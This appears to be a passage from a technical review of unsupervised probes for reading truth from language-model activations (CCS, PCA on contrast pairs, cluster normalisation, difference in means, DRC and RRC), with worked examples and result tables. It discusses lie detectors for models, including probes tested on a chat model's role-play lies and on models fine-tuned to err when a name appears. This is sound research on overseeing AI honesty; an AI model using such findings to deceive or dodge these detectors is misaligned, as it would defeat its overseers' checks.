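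Balancing a dataset usually requires knowing the answers, so a method that depends on balance isn't fully unsupervised. When a question offers two options, shuffling their order avoids this problem, because each position is then correct about half the time. For yes-no questions, one could reword a random half to reverse the answer. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether a plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be "no". Replacing half of these questions with ones that ask whether the plan is safe would balance the answers. But if almost every plan is harmless, the wording of the question would predict the answer, and a probe could score well by detecting the wording.

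### Statements and their negations

The two texts in a standard pair ask the same question and end in different answers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) instead used simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The statements covered scientific facts and companies, and about half of them were true. The model was LLaMA 30b.

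CCS reached a low loss but was only 50% to 57% accurate, depending on the training run. Normalising the activations as Burns and colleagues had done didn't help. The table shows the results for three of the model's 60 layers.

| Layer | CCS loss | Average output for statements | Average output for negations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2% |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8% |
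| 52 | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2% |

All three losses are far below the 0.2 that a probe can reach while ignoring its input. At layers 60 and 56, the probes reached these low losses by detecting negation. They classified almost every plain statement as true and almost every negated one as false, so their answers were confident and consistent but wrong about half the time. At layer 52, the probe relied on some other feature unrelated to truth. Roger's probes, by contrast, had a high loss on new questions but high accuracy, so the loss is a poor guide to accuracy whether it is high or low.

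Normalisation was supposed to prevent exactly this. One reason it failed may be that the probes in the table weren't linear. They had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could use information that remains after the means and standard deviations of the two groups are equal. Suppose the normalised activations are as follows:

| Group | Activations |
|---|---|
| Plain statements | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
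| Negations | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |

Each number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A linear probe's average score before the sigmoid is therefore the same for both groups, so it can't separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can detect whether the two numbers have the same sign, which identifies the group perfectly. However, Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with a variety of methods and settings, so the hidden layer may not be the whole explanation.

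Results from their supervised probes, which had several layers, suggest a deeper problem with the pairs. Probes trained with labels on plain statements about other subjects were 81% to 83% accurate on plain scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

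Scores below chance suggest that the probes had learned a feature that often keeps its value when "not" is added. It might, for example, represent that "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together. Such a feature would help classify plain statements, but it would have the same value in a statement and its negation, so taking the difference between the two would cancel it.

Levinstein and Herrmann didn't run PCA, so their experiment can't show whether PCA would have failed too. If the pair differences contained little about truth, it would probably have done no better. The experiment also has no control with standard question-and-answer pairs on the same model, and it differs from the original paper in several other ways. For example, the activations came from the last word rather than from an answer. Supervised probes had done about equally well at the last word and at the full stop, but the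 choice of token can matter for unsupervised methods, which Schouten and Bloem later tested. The low accuracy is therefore consistent with the claim that CCS gets its accuracy from the pairs, but it could have causes other than the pairs' wording.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS is unlikely to become a lie detector, even with better normalisation, because logical coherence isn't enough to identify truth. Their example is a probe that detects whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". The probabilities of this and its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", also add up to one. They think most of this objection applies to PCA and BSS too. Theorems by Farquhar and colleagues later extended the point to any yes-or-no property of the questions.

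### Normalising within clusters

A better normalisation could still help when one specific feature interferes. EleutherAI's VINC-S used LEACE to erase the information that a linear probe could use to tell which member of a pair an activation came from. EleutherAI also used LEACE to erase information about which paraphrase had produced the activation, but reported no comparison with ordinary normalisation.

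Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalisation to remove distractions such as the added words "Banana" and "Shed". It works in four steps:

1. Average the two activations of each pair, (φ⁺ + φ⁻)/2.
2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar pairs. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, chooses the number of clusters itself and requires at least five pairs in each.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "yes" activations from the "yes" members and the mean of the "no" activations from the "no" members, and divide by the standard deviations.
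4. Train CCS or PCA on the result as usual.

Averaging cancels anything that has opposite values in the two texts, including truth, and keeps anything they share, including the added word. The clusters should therefore separate Banana reviews from Shed reviews without separating true texts from false ones.

To see how this removes the distraction, suppose the pair differences contain two numbers. One represents the combination of the added word with the answer, which misled the probes in the DeepMind experiment, and the other represents truth.

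| Review | Added word | Difference after separate normalisation | Difference after cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Banana | (6, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Bad | Banana | (6, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Good | Shed | (−6, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Bad | Shed | (−6, −2) | (0, −2) |

The first number averages zero over the whole dataset, so separate normalisation leaves it in place and PCA picks it. It is always 6 within the Banana cluster, so subtracting that cluster's means removes it. Truth remains because half of the reviews in each cluster are good.

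That last condition is a weak point, because the formula 16q(1 − q) now applies within each cluster. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so whether it is good or bad remains in the pair's average from step 1. If the algorithm sorted good reviews into one cluster and bad ones into another, all pairs in a cluster would have the same correct answer, and normalisation would remove the information about truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the pair averages to contain no information related to knowledge, and write that this seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

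They tested the method mainly on layer 24 of Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. They trained on 70% of the examples and fitted each probe 50 times. For testing, they returned to ordinary separate normalisation, because a probe should also work on new questions outside the training clusters. The table gives accuracies in percent on film reviews with added distractions.

| Distraction | PCA, separate | PCA, cluster | CCS, separate | CCS, cluster | Supervised probe |
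|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |

With random words, the accuracy of both methods rises from near chance, by 24 points for CCS and 30 for PCA. Neither method changed, and both had failed because of the same unwanted feature in the pair differences. This is some of the clearest evidence that the pairs and their normalisation are a common cause of the methods' accuracy.

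The result is different for Alice's opinion, where CCS gains 21 points and PCA only one, so PCA goes from 12 points ahead of CCS to 8 behind. Both methods used the same activations as each other before and after the change, so the difference must come from the learners. The paper doesn't explain why PCA gained so little. Perhaps a feature with more variance than truth remained after the clustering and appeared mainly in one text of each pair. PCA would then still find that feature, while the consistency loss would penalise it.

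The researchers repeated both experiments on five other models released in 2023 and 2024, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. With random words, cluster normalisation usually improved the unsupervised methods. With Alice's opinion, the improvement was smaller, and on one model, Phi-2, the probes did worse. Cluster normalisation also tended to help on the unmodified prompts in the opinion experiment, which suggests that ordinary film reviews already contain some distractions.

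Laurito and colleagues could not replicate one of the DeepMind results. When the prompt only implied that Alice gets questions about companies wrong, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B remained accurate, and none learned to follow her answers. PCA classified all the company questions correctly with or without the implied opinion. The prompt did affect the model's output, since its zero-shot accuracy on those questions fell from 96% to 39%. The researchers suspect that Mistral-7B is too small to represent Alice's bias as prominently as Chinchilla does, which is about ten times larger. CCS and PCA agree here too, because the correct choice was the most prominent feature of the pair differences.

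### Examples and instructions before the question

Changing the context can also affect what the pairs contain. This could matter most for autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. GPT-J (2021), the only autoregressive model among the six in the original paper, had the lowest CCS accuracy, at about 62%. Imbalance between the answers can't explain this, since Burns and colleagues balanced them.

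Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, looked for the causes of this weakness. They improved CCS on autoregressive models by replicating earlier work by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen, and studied the effect of placing several worked examples before each question. Such examples leave the loss unchanged but may make it clearer what the final "yes" or "no" refers to. They can also reintroduce labels, if someone has to supply the correct answers.

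Bashkansky and colleagues made two other changes that don't affect the pairs. They chose the sign without labels, using statements joined by "and", as the original paper had proposed. They also added early-exit baselines, which take the model's answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. These baselines show where CCS improves on answers the model has already formed at an earlier layer, but they don't show whether better context would have helped PCA just as much.

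Laurito and colleagues tested both methods in a similar experiment on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. They used the default, literal and professor prompts from the DeepMind study, the last two of which include an instruction to avoid common myths. The figures below are accuracies in percent for Mistral-7B with separate normalisation.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
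|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answering | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA on pair differences | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

CCS and PCA have the same accuracy without the instructions, and both improve with them, CCS by 7 to 10 points and PCA by 13. The supervised probe stays at 81%, so the instructions didn't make the correct answers easier to extract with labels. The model's own answers didn't improve either. The most likely explanation is that truth became more prominent among the pair differences, which helps only methods that have to find it without labels. Plots of the activations support this, since the split between true and false lay slightly closer to the top principal component with the instructions.

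Cluster normalisation changed no CCS or PCA figure by more than one point. Laurito and colleagues take this to mean that there was no separate distraction to remove and that the prompt changed the knowledge feature itself. They see this as a limitation, as the DeepMind team did before them.

They had chosen CommonClaim because they thought too many questions in TruthfulQA, the dataset in the DeepMind version, were ambiguous. When they repeated the experiment on TruthfulQA, accuracy varied too much between probes to support any conclusion, so the CommonClaim result is better evidence of how instructions affect PCA and CCS. With the extra context from either instruction, PCA came within two points of the supervised probe's accuracy without using the CCS loss, while CCS remained three to six points below PCA.

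## Mean differences, and probes trained with and without pairs

The simplest way to turn a set of pairs into one direction is to average the pair differences, but without labels this average is always zero. Several papers report that a "difference in means" separates true from false statements as well as CCS or better. That method uses labels, so the results don't show that something simpler than PCA would work without them.

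### The average pair difference

Separate normalisation has already subtracted the group means μ⁺ and μ⁻, so averaging the pair differences over the same questions gives

E[z⁺ − z⁻] = (E[φ⁺] − μ⁺) − (E[φ⁻] − μ⁻) = 0

This holds for every model, layer and dataset. Skipping the normalisation doesn't help, because the average is then μ⁺ − μ⁻, which mostly reflects the words "yes" and "no". In the invented model with two numbers per activation, this average is (10, 0), because the second number, which represents truth, cancels out. PCA, BSS and CCS can work without labels only because they use how pair differences vary between questions.

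Labels fix the average by putting each pair in the right order. Let s be 1 when "yes" is correct and −1 when "no" is correct. Multiplying a pair difference by s makes it point from the false text to the true one, and the average becomes

E[s(z⁺ − z⁻)] = mean of the true texts − mean of the false texts

because every pair contributes one text to each group. In the invented model this is (0, 2), the truth direction. One label per question has turned a useless average into a perfect classifier. When the difference in means does well, it is evidence that a very simple direction can separate true from false, but it isn't evidence that one can find that direction without labels.

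*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes PCA and the mean difference as two ways to get a direction from pairs of positive and negative examples, and cites earlier work in which the mean difference often did better. Sorting the examples into positive and negative requires labels, and it can put PCA at a disadvantage. If every difference runs from incorrect to correct, they all share the component that marks correctness, and centring them before PCA removes it. In the invented model, the sorted differences are (0, 2) and (0, 2), so centring leaves only zeros. Shuffling the order within pairs avoids the problem. A result on sorted pairs is therefore a poor guide to how PCA performs in the unsupervised setting of Burns and colleagues.

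### Difference in means as a classifier

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the difference in means with logistic regression and CCS on the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used short statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." and read the activation at the full stop. For CCS, they paired statements about cities with their negations, and statements of the form "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y".

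Their mass-mean probe centres the activations and uses θ = μ_true − μ_false as its weights. For new examples of the kind it was trained on, they also multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which makes the method equivalent to LDA. They preferred the mean difference because logistic regression can find a good boundary without finding the direction in which the model stores truth. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, truth adds 1 or −1 to the first, and an unrelated feature adds 0.5 or −0.5 to both.

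| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| True, with the feature | (1.5, 0.5) |
| True, without it | (0.5, −0.5) |
| False, with the feature | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| False, without it | (−1.5, −0.5) |

The difference in means is (2, 0), exactly the direction along which truth varies. Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), because the unrelated feature cancels along that direction and the gap between true and false is wider. Both directions classify all four statements correctly, but adding them to an activation has different effects. Adding (2, 0) to the activation of the false statement with the feature gives (1.5, 0.5), the activation of the true statement with the feature. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (0.5, −0.5), which changes the truth value but also removes the feature.

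The tilt can also improve accuracy. If the unrelated feature added 2 or −2 instead, logistic regression would still classify all four statements correctly, while the difference in means would get only two right.

All three methods generalised about equally well on the two larger models. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference in means did worse than the other two methods.

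When the training set contained statements and their opposites, logistic regression was given the truth labels but not the pairings, while CCS was given only the pairings. Either kind of information was enough on these simple datasets. Levinstein and Herrmann, however, found that CCS performed near chance on LLaMA 30b with their pairs of statements and negations. Their statements were more varied, and they read the activation at the last word. Marks and Tegmark found that the top principal components of activations at that position sometimes reflected the word itself, such as "China", regardless of truth. This would hurt an unsupervised method more than one with labels.

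### Changing the model's answer

The three methods differed more when Marks and Tegmark used their directions to change the model's output. They gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They added the probe's direction to the activations around the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted the direction if the statement was true. An effect of 0 means the output didn't change, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a true one, or a true statement FALSE as confidently as it would a false one. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for turning false into true and the second is for turning true into false.

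| Training statements | Model | Logistic regression | Difference in means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | 13B | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.31, 0.73 |
| Cities and negations | 70B | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.55, 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller | 13B | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.08, 0.17 |
| Larger and smaller | 70B | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 | 0.57, 1.02 |

The difference in means had an average effect of 0.76 and the largest effect in seven of the eight comparisons. CCS, which uses no labels, averaged 0.55, about the same as logistic regression trained with labels (0.53). Mallen and colleagues also found that the difference in means changed their models' answers much more than logistic regression or LDA did, and removing this direction had left Roger's linear probes near chance.

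But a large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also took the difference in means between texts with a likely final word and texts with an unlikely one. The resulting probe classified true and false statements poorly, and did worse than chance on some datasets. On the 13-billion-parameter model, its direction still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54.

### Opposites in the training data

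Supervised probes also did better when Marks and Tegmark trained them on statements together with their opposites, even though these probes never compare the two members of a pair. Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a model of the activations that helps explain this. They approximate the activation of a statement about a given topic as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

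| Training statements | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| Plain only | 2t_G + 2t_P |
| Negated only | 2t_G − 2t_P |
| Equal numbers of both | 2t_G |

A probe trained only on plain statements therefore mixes the two directions. If they are perpendicular and t_P is longer, the probe will classify negated statements backwards, which could explain the below-chance scores that Levinstein and Herrmann observed. Adding negated statements to the training data removes t_P from the probe's direction.

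Taking the difference within a pair removes it too. If a plain statement has truth value τ, its negation has truth value −τ, and their difference is

(μ + τ·t_G + τ·t_P) − (μ − τ·t_G + τ·t_P) = 2τ·t_G

A method that uses labels can thus get from a balanced mixture of statements what CCS and PCA get from matched pairs. It doesn't need each statement to be matched with its negation.

The subtraction also removes μ, and removing it matters more for a method without labels. Bürger and colleagues found that the two truth directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the original activations of plain and negated statements. Without pairs, PCA would probably miss these directions, but a supervised method can use the labels to find them.

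### Newer models

Bürger and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. They trained on five of six topics, including negations, and tested on the sixth. They also tested the same kind of probes on lies that the chat version of the model told while playing a role, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. This test had 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies. For the difference in means, they used labels to learn both the direction and position of the boundary.

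*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) repeats the test on unseen topics with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before and after removing half of the model's weights. The table gives accuracies in percent with standard deviations.

| Model and test | Logistic regression | Difference in means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unseen topics | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 84.8 ± 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, role-play | 79 ± 8 | 90.5 ± 1.5 | 73 ± 12 |
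| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unseen topics | 90.1 ± 1.3 | 90.2 ± 0.5 | 82.2 ± 7.7 |
| The same with half the weights removed | 77.8 ± 2.5 | 74.9 ± 1.8 | 55.2 ± 2.4 |

Both supervised methods beat CCS in every row, so the near-tie that Marks and Tegmark found doesn't hold here. Neither supervised method is better on every test. The difference in means does much better on role-play, perhaps because its direction depends less on details of the training statements. CCS varies more between runs on the intact models. Some of that variation may come from its random starts, which closed-form alternatives such as the one by Schouten and Bloem avoid.

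The pruned model shows most clearly what labels contribute. Methods that used labels still reached 75% to 78% accuracy on its activations, but CCS, which doesn't use labels, fell almost to chance. Pruning may have made truth less prominent in the pair differences without removing it.

Unlike these comparisons, *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) includes PCA, on tasks that ask which of two texts is better or more plausible. Across four model families, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, PCA-based probes agreed with human judgements better than calibrated prompting did, except on the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. Supervised probes did better still in every case, so labels gave an advantage over PCA here, as they had over CCS on true and false statements.

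Canavan and colleagues tested both CCS and PCA on Llama 3.1 models. When they trained the probes only on wrong solutions to maths problems, both methods did as well as with balanced data, or better, which the algebra for unbalanced answers doesn't predict. Training only on correct solutions made both much worse, as expected.

One possible explanation is that normalisation removes only the average of the truth signal. If the model represents some wrong solutions as much more wrong than others, this variation remains in the pair differences, where both CCS and PCA can find it. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, which doesn't change when all scores shift equally. Correct solutions may vary less in how correct they look. Either way, CCS and PCA succeeded and failed in the same cases.

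They also failed together when a professor's opinion in the prompt favoured one of two solutions at random. Cluster normalisation, which had helped on film reviews with added words, made no appreciable difference. Another test measured transfer between tasks by using a probe trained with labels on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons to detect malicious computer commands. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. On the smaller model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

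CCS also has modest accuracy on harder tasks, even when the layer and sign are chosen to maximise it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 67% on maths problems and 63% on TruthfulQA under these conditions. Another unsupervised method, which looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, reached 77% and 91%. Logical consistency may therefore be useful when combined with other criteria, although this comparison doesn't separate its contribution from that of predictability.

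Supervised probes can fail too. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a mean-difference probe on Llama 3 8B separated true and false statements about cities well, but its scores for individual tokens suggested that it relied on proxies for truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe based on the work of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues performed close to chance when the model played a persona that contradicted the facts. Reading a later token and using the chat format improved the probe, and adding what the paper calls forced-opposite questions to the labelled training data improved it further. The choice of training examples therefore matters even when every example has a label.

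### The same learner with and without pairs

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the pairs, because CCS differs from the other methods both in using pairs and in not using labels. Mallen and colleagues came closer by training the same supervised methods with and without pairs. They used their fine-tuned models from 2023, which give wrong answers when Bob's name is in the prompt.

Their single-text probes read the last token of the prompt, before any answer. The pair versions read the answer token in both texts of a contrast pair and join the two activations into one list twice as long. The score of such a probe has the form

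w₁ᵀφ⁺ + w₂ᵀφ⁻

If w₂ = −w₁, this is the same as reading the pair difference, but the probe is free to weight the two texts differently.

The table gives the percentage that each probe recovered of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's errors and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. All the probes were trained on Alice's examples and tested on Bob's, first with questions of every difficulty, and then with Alice's easiest quarter for training and Bob's hardest for testing.

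| Probe | Labels | Pairs | All questions | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | No | 81 | 68 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | 89 | 75 |
| Difference in means | Yes | No | 76 | 69 |
| Difference in means | Yes | Yes | 85 | 72 |
| LDA | Yes | No | 73 | 60 |
| CCS | No | Yes | 66 | 54 |
| PCA on pair differences | No | Yes | 66 | 54 |

With logistic regression, pairs add 8 points in the first test and 7 in the second. The second gain corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.76 to 0.79. In that test, pairs help on seven of the nine tasks with reliable scores, most of all on squaring (59% to 75%) and multiplication (73% to 88%). They make the probe slightly worse on science questions and subtraction.

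Logistic regression recovers 91% as much without pairs as with them in both tests, and the difference in means recovers 89% as much in one test and 96% in the other. Removing the labels reduces recovery much more. CCS and PCA recover only 72% to 74% as much as logistic regression on the same pairs, and less than any of the supervised probes without pairs.

The experiment varies more than the use of pairs. The pair probes also have twice as many weights, and they read a later token, where the model has had another step to process the answer. Both differences could inflate the gain. But the fine-tuning hadn't covered the answer token, which could make the pairs look less useful than they are. Logistic regression on the "yes" text alone would help separate these effects, because it would read the same token without comparing two answers.

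In later layers, supervised probes sometimes did well on Alice's questions but reproduced Bob's errors on Bob's questions. CCS and PCA rarely did this, an advantage that the averages don't show. Their accuracy on Alice's questions was therefore a better guide to how well they would work on Bob's.

That advantage depends on uniform pairs. In a further test on Mistral 7B, the researchers wrote the questions in at least ten styles instead of one. They also tried putting varied text inside a standard frame that always ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. The figures are again percentages of the gap recovered from easy to hard questions.

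| Probe | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, in a standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63 | 70 | 57 |
| Logistic regression on pairs | 87 | 83 | 65 |
| Difference in means | 74 | 74 | 78 |
| Difference in means on pairs | 87 | 71 | 78 |
| CCS | 67 | −1 | 52 |
| PCA on pair differences | 59 | 6 | 64 |

With mixed templates, CCS and PCA recovered almost nothing, while every supervised probe still recovered at least 70%. This is probably because the difference between the two answers now varied with the template. A normalisation that treats all templates alike can't remove that variation, but a probe trained with labels can learn to ignore it. The standard frame brought CCS and PCA back above 50%, without any change to either method or any training labels.

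## A 2025 test in which PCA sometimes fails and CCS does not

Mixed templates greatly reduced the accuracy of both CCS and PCA. In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem reported that a much smaller change could do the same to PCA alone. They read the activations one token later, at the full stop after the answer. On three of their nine datasets, this lowered PCA's accuracy from at least 94% to little better than chance, while CCS stayed above 90%.

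They used layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. Three of the datasets contain short statements about numbers, Spanish words and cities, like those Marks and Tegmark used. Four come from the original CCS paper. The other two, EntailmentBank and SNLI, test whether a claim follows from some context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues had already turned both into contrast pairs in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). In one EntailmentBank pair, for example, both texts contain the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight and the answer "June". One text ends by saying that this answer is correct, and the other ends by saying that it is incorrect. The answer token is the word "correct" or "incorrect", and the period token is the full stop after it.

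Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starts on each dataset. Some of the accuracies they report are below 50%, so unlike Burns and colleagues, they can't have chosen each probe's sign by its test score.

### Training with half of the loss

The CCS loss of Burns and colleagues has two terms, a consistency loss and a confidence loss, and Schouten and Bloem trained probes without each in turn. Accuracy stayed high on most of their datasets without the consistency loss, including 94% on Amazon reviews and 81% on IMDb film reviews. With the full loss, the median is 93% or 94% on Amazon and 87% or 88% on IMDb, depending on the token. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% when they removed the confidence loss.

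Accuracy falls because training on consistency alone does little to move a probe from a random start to a useful direction. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of zero, and any direction along which the activations barely vary comes close to this. Schouten and colleagues point out that a direction can even be perpendicular to every activation in the training data, which is a common problem when there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation. An accuracy of 60% to 70% is roughly what untrained probes achieve elsewhere. They averaged 64% on the models from 2020 and 2021 that Fry and colleagues tested.

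The confidence loss partly enforces consistency, so the high accuracy without the consistency loss is weaker evidence than it seems that consistency is unnecessary. The confidence loss is small only if at least one text in every pair gets a low probability. Because normalisation makes the scores of each group average zero, a probe without a constant term can't give every text a low score. If some texts get high scores, their partners must get low ones to keep the loss small.

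The four questions used earlier to compare PCA with CCS show the effect. The two texts in each pair had exactly opposite scores on the truth direction and identical scores on the topic direction, while the one-sided feature varied only among the "yes" texts. The table gives the lowest loss that a probe without a constant term can approach along each direction.

| Direction | Confidence loss alone | Consistency loss alone |
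|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided feature | 0.125 | 0 |
| Topic | 0.25 | 0 |

The confidence loss ranks the three directions correctly, but the consistency loss doesn't distinguish them, because a weight of zero satisfies it in all three. Removing the consistency loss drops the requirement that the two probabilities add up to one, but keeps much of the pressure to label one text true and the other false. This argument depends on Schouten and colleagues writing the linear CCS probe without a constant term. A probe with one could satisfy the confidence loss by calling every text false.

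Schouten and Bloem emphasise that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, an effect they examined by comparing the probes' weights with the top principal components. A probe can become confident by increasing its weights or by using a direction along which the activations already vary widely. The second way needs smaller weights, so gradient descent tends to reach it sooner. Since the two texts of a pair differ only in the answer, the contrast between them will usually lie along a direction with high variance. The confidence loss favours that direction for much the same reason that PCA does.

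On this account, CCS should have trouble when something else varies more than truth does, and PCA should have even more trouble because it measures only variance.

### One token later

The table gives accuracies in percent at both tokens. For CCS, it gives the median of the 30 runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Dataset | CCS, answer token | PCA, answer token | CCS, period token | PCA, period token |
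|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 (100–100) | 100 | 92 (92–92) | 56 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 (99–99) | 98 | 99 (99–99) | 99 |
| Cities | 99 (99–99) | 99 | 98 (98–99) | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 (94–94) | 94 | 93 (92–93) | 53 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 (86–88) | 87 | 88 (87–89) | 87 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 (84–87) | 82 | 93 (48–94) | 86 |
| SNLI | 86 (49–90) | 77 | 85 (81–93) | 81 |
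| COPA | 55 (51–68) | 54 | 47 (47–52) | 49 |
| RTE | 50 (46–61) | 49 | 57 (45–68) | 58 |

At the answer token, PCA comes within a point of the median CCS run on the first five datasets, where CCS hardly varied between starts. PCA is 4 points behind on EntailmentBank and 9 behind on SNLI. Averaged over all nine datasets, the gap is 1.8 points, similar to the gaps in the original paper.

At the period token, the average gap is 14.7 points, and almost all of it comes from number comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews. Every CCS run succeeded on these easy datasets, so a lucky start can't explain the difference.

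PCA on pair differences uses only the first principal component, but the information it missed was in later ones. Schouten and Bloem also tested the next four components. On number comparisons, the fourth component classified 94% of the questions correctly. On cities and Amazon reviews, the second component reached 97% and 92%. Someone with labels could have picked these components immediately, but the PCA procedure has no way to identify them without labels.

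Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably found a direction with high overall variance, but they don't identify the feature behind it. Either a one-sided feature or a very large feature with almost the same value in both texts could explain this. Subtraction removes only the shared part, and if the feature is large enough, what is left can still vary more than truth does.

A few unusual pairs could also be responsible. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which looks for the main direction of pair differences in small language models, warns that this method weights each pair by the squared length of its difference, so a pair whose difference is ten times longer counts a hundred times as much. If activations at some period tokens are unusually large, those pairs could decide the result. The paper concludes that such pairs didn't produce the truth direction it found, but they may still explain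 the result for Llama-2-7b at the period token.

CCS was more stable than PCA when the token changed. This agrees with Roger's finding that adding a full stop did not harm CCS on GPT-J, although other endings did. He had not tested PCA.

### Consistency relative to size

Schouten and Bloem argue that CCS succeeds because it approximately searches for relative contrast consistency, where the sum of a pair's two scores is small compared with the scores themselves.

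One probe might give a pair of texts the scores 0.01 and 0.01, while another gives them 5 and −4.8. The first probe assigns both texts a probability of about 0.5, so its consistency loss is about 0.000025. The second probe's loss is about 0.000002. Both losses are practically zero, but only the second probe separates the two texts. The sum of the scores is twice as large as either score for the first probe, but only about 4% of the larger score for the second.

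The original loss measures the sum through the sigmoid instead of making this comparison, and it adds the confidence loss to keep the probe away from scores near zero. Schouten and Bloem call this an imperfect solution because the confidence loss introduces a preference for high variance that is unrelated to whether the scores cancel. They instead compare the variances directly.

### The two eigenvalue methods

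For a direction θ of length 1, let X and Y again be the scores of the "yes" and "no" texts. Difference-relative contrast (DRC) asks how much larger the squared pair differences are than the squared scores themselves, added up over all pairs:

DRC(θ) = Σ(X − Y)² − Σ(X² + Y²) = −2ΣXY

This is the product term from the decomposition of PCA, which the midpoint-displacement loss also isolates at λ = 0.5. Writing Z⁺ and Z⁻ for the matrices whose rows are the normalised activations, the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of

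−(Z⁺ᵀZ⁻ + Z⁻ᵀZ⁺)

Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides where DRC subtracts:

RRC(θ) = Σ(X − Y)² / Σ(X² + Y²) = 1 − 2ΣXY / Σ(X² + Y²)

This ratio is 2 when the scores are exact opposites, 1 when they are uncorrelated and 0 when they are identical. Both methods have a closed-form solution, so neither needs random starts or gradient descent.

The four-question example shows how they differ from PCA. Truth again scores 1 or −1 in one text of each pair and the exact opposite in the other. The one-sided feature scores 3 or −3 in one text and 0 in the other. A new feature scores 30, 30, −30 and −30 in the "yes" texts and 27, 27, −27 and −27 in the "no" texts, so its scores are large but almost the same within each pair.

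| Direction | PCA: Σ(X − Y)² | Σ(X² + Y²) | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| One-sided feature | 36 | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| Large, nearly shared feature | 36 | 6,516 | −6,480 | 0.006 |

These are sums over four pairs, so they are four times the averages given earlier for the same example. PCA prefers either of the other features to truth, while DRC and RRC both choose truth. PCA doesn't account for the size of the scores that produced the differences. This is clearest for the nearly shared feature, whose pair differences are larger than those of truth but tiny compared with its scores.

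DRC still favours large scores to some extent. If the truth scores were ten times smaller, DRC would fall from 8 to 0.08, but RRC would remain at 2. Ignoring size completely, as RRC does, is a problem when there are fewer training pairs than the 4,096 numbers in each Llama-2-7b activation. There will then usually be many directions along which every training pair has exactly opposite scores. All of them reach the maximum ratio, including those that fit only noise, so some further step is needed to narrow the choice.

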